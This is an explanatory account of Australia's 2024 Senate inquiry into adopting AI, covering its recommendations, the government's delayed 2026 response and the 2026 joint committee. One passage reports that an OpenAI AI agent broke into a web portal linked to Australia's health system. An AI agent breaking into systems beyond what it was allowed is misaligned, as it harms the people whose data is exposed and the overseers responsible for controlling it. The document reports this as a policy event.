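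In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, Pocock (2024) supported all the chair's recommendations but wanted some to go "further, faster". He asked the government to introduce its law on high-risk AI in the next sitting period and to ban AI in electoral material before the election. He also wanted a stronger Copyright Act and a national register of copyright works.

Pocock was the only member to ask for a national AI safety centre, and he wanted the government to fund it in the next budget. He quoted Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, which had proposed such a body in its submission. Sadler had told the committee that the existing National AI Centre had a competing purpose because it promoted adoption, and he favoured a separate institute like Britain's.

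The Coalition members and Pocock did agree in criticising the large technology companies. McGrath and Reynolds complained that Meta had not answered questions about whether it trained its AI on private messages. Pocock accused multinational technology companies of treating governments with "continued disdain", and singled out Google, Meta and Amazon for their lack of openness with the committee.

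## Why was the report put back to November 2024, and what followed?

The Senate moved the committee's deadline from 19 September to 26 November 2024 so that it could consider how generative AI affected the United States election on 5 November. The committee found little effect. The government did not respond to the committee's reports until April 2026, when it declined to adopt the main recommendation, an AI law. Less than five months later, Parliament set up another AI committee.

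### The extension

The committee was first given just under six months to report. Submissions closed on 10 May, and the Australian Senate counts 245 public ones. The committee held hearings in Canberra on 20 May and in Sydney the next day, then four more in Canberra on 16 and 17 July, 16 August and 11 September. The last hearing was eight days before the report was originally due.

On 17 September 2024, two days before the report was due, the Senate agreed to give the committee nearly ten more weeks. Australia had to hold a federal election by May 2025, so the US election campaign was a chance to see beforehand what deepfakes might do.

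The American election was probably not the only reason for the delay. The committee held no more hearings after the extension, and its final report covers the election in five short paragraphs with no footnotes. Without the extension, the members would have had eight days after hearing their last witnesses to settle a report on AI law, copyright, work, automated decisions and data centres. Some drafting had begun by then, since the first chapter's footnotes show that its writers were looking up definitions as early as 28 July. But the recommendations were harder to agree on than the definitions, and the government had only just published its own options for an AI law.

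### The interim report and the American election

The committee presented its interim report on elections on 10 October 2024, before the American result was known. The final report gives the year as 2023, which is plainly a slip because the committee did not yet exist. The interim report covered AI's potential to influence elections and weaken public trust in democracy, and what governments could do about it. It made five recommendations, including the voluntary codes for the 2025 election that divided the members.

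Reporting in October gave the government some time to act before Australians voted. It also meant that the committee made its recommendations on elections before it had the evidence the Senate had extended the inquiry to obtain.

In November the committee wrote that AI "appears not to have had a significant impact" on the American campaign or its result, and that there were relatively few reports of deepfakes meant to mislead voters. It found significant disinformation, some of it from Russia, but said the more notable incidents, such as fake videos of ballot fraud and hoax bomb threats to polling places, had not involved AI-generated content.

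This was a quick judgement, made three weeks after the vote. There may have been more deepfakes than the few reported, because a convincing one can go unnoticed. Still, AI had not caused the obvious disruption that many people feared.

The finding did not change the committee's five recommendations, which it endorsed again. It added that governments should hold social media platforms accountable for what they publish. This addition fits the evidence better than the rules on AI content do, because platforms spread false videos whether or not they were made with AI.

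### The final report

Sources differ by a day on when the final report was released. Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024) reports that the committee tabled it "today (27 November)". But AAP reported its release "late on Tuesday", which was 26 November, and the Copyright Agency (2024) gives the same date. The International Publishers Association's *Australian Senate committee recommends action on AI* also dates the end of the inquiry to 26 November. The report was due that day, and no source mentions a second extension. Cyber Daily published its article on the morning of 27 November or later, and probably gave the article's date as the tabling date.

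The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) lists the 13 recommendations. The first three called for an economy-wide law on high-risk uses of AI, which would define those uses by general principles and an open-ended list that included general-purpose models. The fourth sought more support for Australian AI, especially where the country already had an advantage or could draw on First Nations perspectives. Three on work called for treating AI that affects workers' rights as high-risk, applying health and safety law to it, and consulting workers and employers about further rules. Three on copyright called for continued consultation with creators, for developers to be open about, and pay for, the copyrighted works they use to train AI, and for a way to pay creators when companies sell AI output based on their work. Two on automated decisions called for a right for people to ask how largely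 automated decisions about them were made, and for a consistent legal framework for such decisions in government services, with a body to monitor them. The last asked for a coordinated approach to the growth of data centres and other AI infrastructure.

The committee was mostly urging the government to act on ideas already in front of it. The proposed AI law was the third option in the government's own consultation paper, and the recommendations on automated decisions came from a review of the Privacy Act and from the royal commission into Robodebt.

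### The government's response

The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response in the House of Representatives on 1 April 2026, a little over 16 months after the final report. Since passing a resolution in 1973, the Senate has expected governments to respond to its committees within three months. By that standard, the response was due in late February 2025 and arrived about 13 months late.

The May 2025 election explains only part of the delay in the government's reply. The government had missed the deadline before the campaign began, and it then took most of another year to respond. It was probably waiting for its National AI Plan, which it released on 2 December 2025 and used as the framework for its reply. The industry department also had to consult 21 other departments and agencies.

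The delay mattered most for the interim report, because the voluntary codes were meant for an election that had taken place eleven months earlier. The government reported that its election integrity taskforce had found that AI did not interfere with running the vote and was unlikely to have affected trust in the result. The government's 2024 bill on labelling election material had not become law, and the government said it would consider changes to electoral law after another parliamentary committee finished reviewing the 2025 election.

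The government grouped its answers by theme and did not mark each recommendation as accepted or rejected, so it is hard to tell what it decided. On the proposed AI law, it said that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks, and listed existing privacy, consumer protection, workplace, anti-discrimination and other laws. It also promised specific changes, such as a duty on technology companies to make their online products safer. None of these amounted to the single law that the committee wanted. Webb and colleagues, writing that August, considered such a law ruled out.

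There is a reasonable case for the government's approach, because a company that uses AI to discriminate against job applicants can break existing law, and a new regime might duplicate the old one, as the committee had acknowledged. But the response contained no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models, which were the committee's main example of something that existing rules did not fit well.

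It did include A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year, for an AI Safety Institute. The institute would test the most advanced models and advise ministers and regulators, but "will not be a regulator". Pocock, an independent member of the committee, had asked for a safety centre in his additional comments in 2024. The institute is closer to his request than to any of the committee's 13 recommendations.

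The government's answers on other subjects were mixed. It had ruled out a copyright exception that would let developers copy works for training without permission. It was consulting on licensing and on a cheaper way to bring small copyright claims, but did not commit to making companies disclose what they trained on. It had accepted the royal commission's two recommendations on automated decisions, and was still developing the legal framework and considering the right to an explanation. A narrower rule, due to start on 10 December 2026, would require organisations' privacy policies to describe their use of substantially automated decisions. The government was also working with the states on voluntary principles for data centres.

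On work, the government cited research finding that only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation. It promised more consultation and training, and pointed to existing reviews of workplace law. It did not agree to classify AI that affects workers' rights as high-risk.

Tim Ayres, who had sponsored the 2024 motion to create the committee, became Minister for Industry and Innovation after the 2025 election. The industry department coordinated the government's response, which turned down the inquiry's main proposal, so Ayres was probably the minister responsible for it, though the published version doesn't name one.

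### A joint committee in 2026

The government soon began to change its position. By August 2026, according to Webb and colleagues, it had announced an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and mandatory Australian standards for AI, with legislation expected early in 2027. On 20 August both Houses agreed to create the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

This time Labor backed what Hastie and colleagues called "the Opposition's initiative". Unlike the joint committee McGrath had proposed in 2024, the new one had a Labor chair, Jo Briskey, a member of the House of Representatives. That probably made it easier for Labor to agree, although AI had also become a much larger political issue by then.

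The opposition's senior member was Jonathon Duniam, a Liberal senator for Tasmania. News outlets disagree about his title. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) and Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) call him co-chair, while Brookes's *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (2026) calls him deputy chair. Brookes is more likely to be right, because Australian parliamentary committees normally have one chair and one deputy. "Co-chair" may loosely describe how he and Briskey appeared before the press together.

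Besides security and creative work, the committee's subjects included the adequacy of existing laws, productivity and living standards. The lawyers Webb and colleagues count 13 areas, while the campaign group GetUp counts 14 terms of reference in its online petition *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026). GetUp may have counted a general clause on related matters that the lawyers left out.

The joint committee had more subjects to cover than its predecessor but much less time.

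| | Senate committee, 2024 | Joint committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 26 March 2024 | 20 August 2026 |
| Proposed by | Labor, the Greens and Pocock | Coalition |
| Chair | Labor | Labor |
| Deputy chair | Greens | Liberal |
| Time for submissions | 45 days | 25 days |
| Time to report | 177 days, extended to 245 | 102 days |
| Final recommendations | 13 | At least 44 |

The petitioner complained that 16 working days was too short for submissions to a genuine inquiry, and suspected that the two major parties had already decided the findings. The petition's only evidence for that suspicion is the timetable. A more ordinary explanation for the haste is that a report in November could inform the legislation planned for early 2027. But a short deadline favours companies and lobby groups with staff ready to write submissions.

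The petition also objected that Labor and the Coalition dominated the committee, with Kate Chaney, a member of the House of Representatives, as the only independent. This seems inconsistent with the dissenting report later written by David Pocock, who is also an independent. He may have joined after the petition appeared in early September, or taken part as a participating member. Either way, the two parties had agreed to create the committee and did not need crossbench votes when they agreed on its findings.

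### The letter to the prime minister

The committee gave the government early advice in October, following a security breach. In June, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken into a web portal linked to Australia's health system. The public did not learn of this until September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee early in October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

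Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* that it was "disappointing" that committee members had not asked Kwon harder questions. Brookes reported that when Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied any such questions himself.

The letter went to Anthony Albanese on the night of 12 October. According to Xinhua, the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, and it asked for an immediate review of how the government protected its own data. The 2024 committee had mentioned catastrophic risks only briefly and proposed nothing so intrusive, but its successor was responding to an actual breach by much more capable systems.

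Pocock complained that an adviser in the prime minister's office had checked the letter before the committee sent it. The Queenslander reported that AAP had seen the marked copy, in which the adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently.

The marked copy is good evidence that the prime minister's office saw a draft and tried to influence it, but it does not show that the committee changed its advice as a result. Pocock still had reason to object, because a parliamentary committee is supposed to scrutinise the government, and this letter was addressed to the prime minister, whose office had commented on it.

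### The final report of 2026

In April the government had stressed that its new safety institute would not be a regulator. In November it proposed an AI safety regulator, and iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* linked the plan to the breach of the health portal. The breach may well explain that proposal, but it cannot explain the whole change of policy, because the government had announced mandatory standards before the breach became public.

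The joint committee delivered its final report by 24 November, within its original deadline. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports more than 40 recommendations and quotes from number 44. The committee backed the safety regulator that the prime minister had announced on 10 November. It also wanted companies to pay creators whose work they used to train AI, with penalties for those that refused, and employers to consult their staff before introducing AI. These last two subjects had also taken up much of the 2024 inquiry.

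The joint committee also recommended a new parliamentary committee dedicated to monitoring AI. Its October letter had described a similar body, an ongoing inquiry that could quickly review new regulation. In March 2025, Parliament's audit committee had already called for a joint committee on AI and emerging technologies established by statute (Medianet, 2025). A committee established by an Act of Parliament would be more permanent than one established by resolution, which lasts only for one inquiry or one Parliament.

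What happened to the 2024 reports supports the idea. After the select committee ended, no committee was specifically responsible for pressing for an answer during the 16 months before the government replied. Individual senators could still ask questions, but they could not recall witnesses in the committee's name or update its findings as the technology changed.

Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent from the joint committee's report. In *Pocock*, an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia (CPA), he accuses Labor and the Coalition of putting foreign AI companies ahead of Australians. He wanted a 5 per cent levy on data centre revenue and a pause on approving new centres until stricter rules were in place.

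He had also changed his position on copyright. In 2024 he had asked for a stronger Copyright Act, but he now wanted the government to leave the Act alone, enforce it and help creators negotiate licences. He would accept changes only after full public consultation, detailed analysis and the consent of most rights holders. He probably still wanted stronger protection, but with the major parties eager to attract AI companies, he seems to have decided that any new copyright law was more likely to weaken creators' rights than strengthen them.
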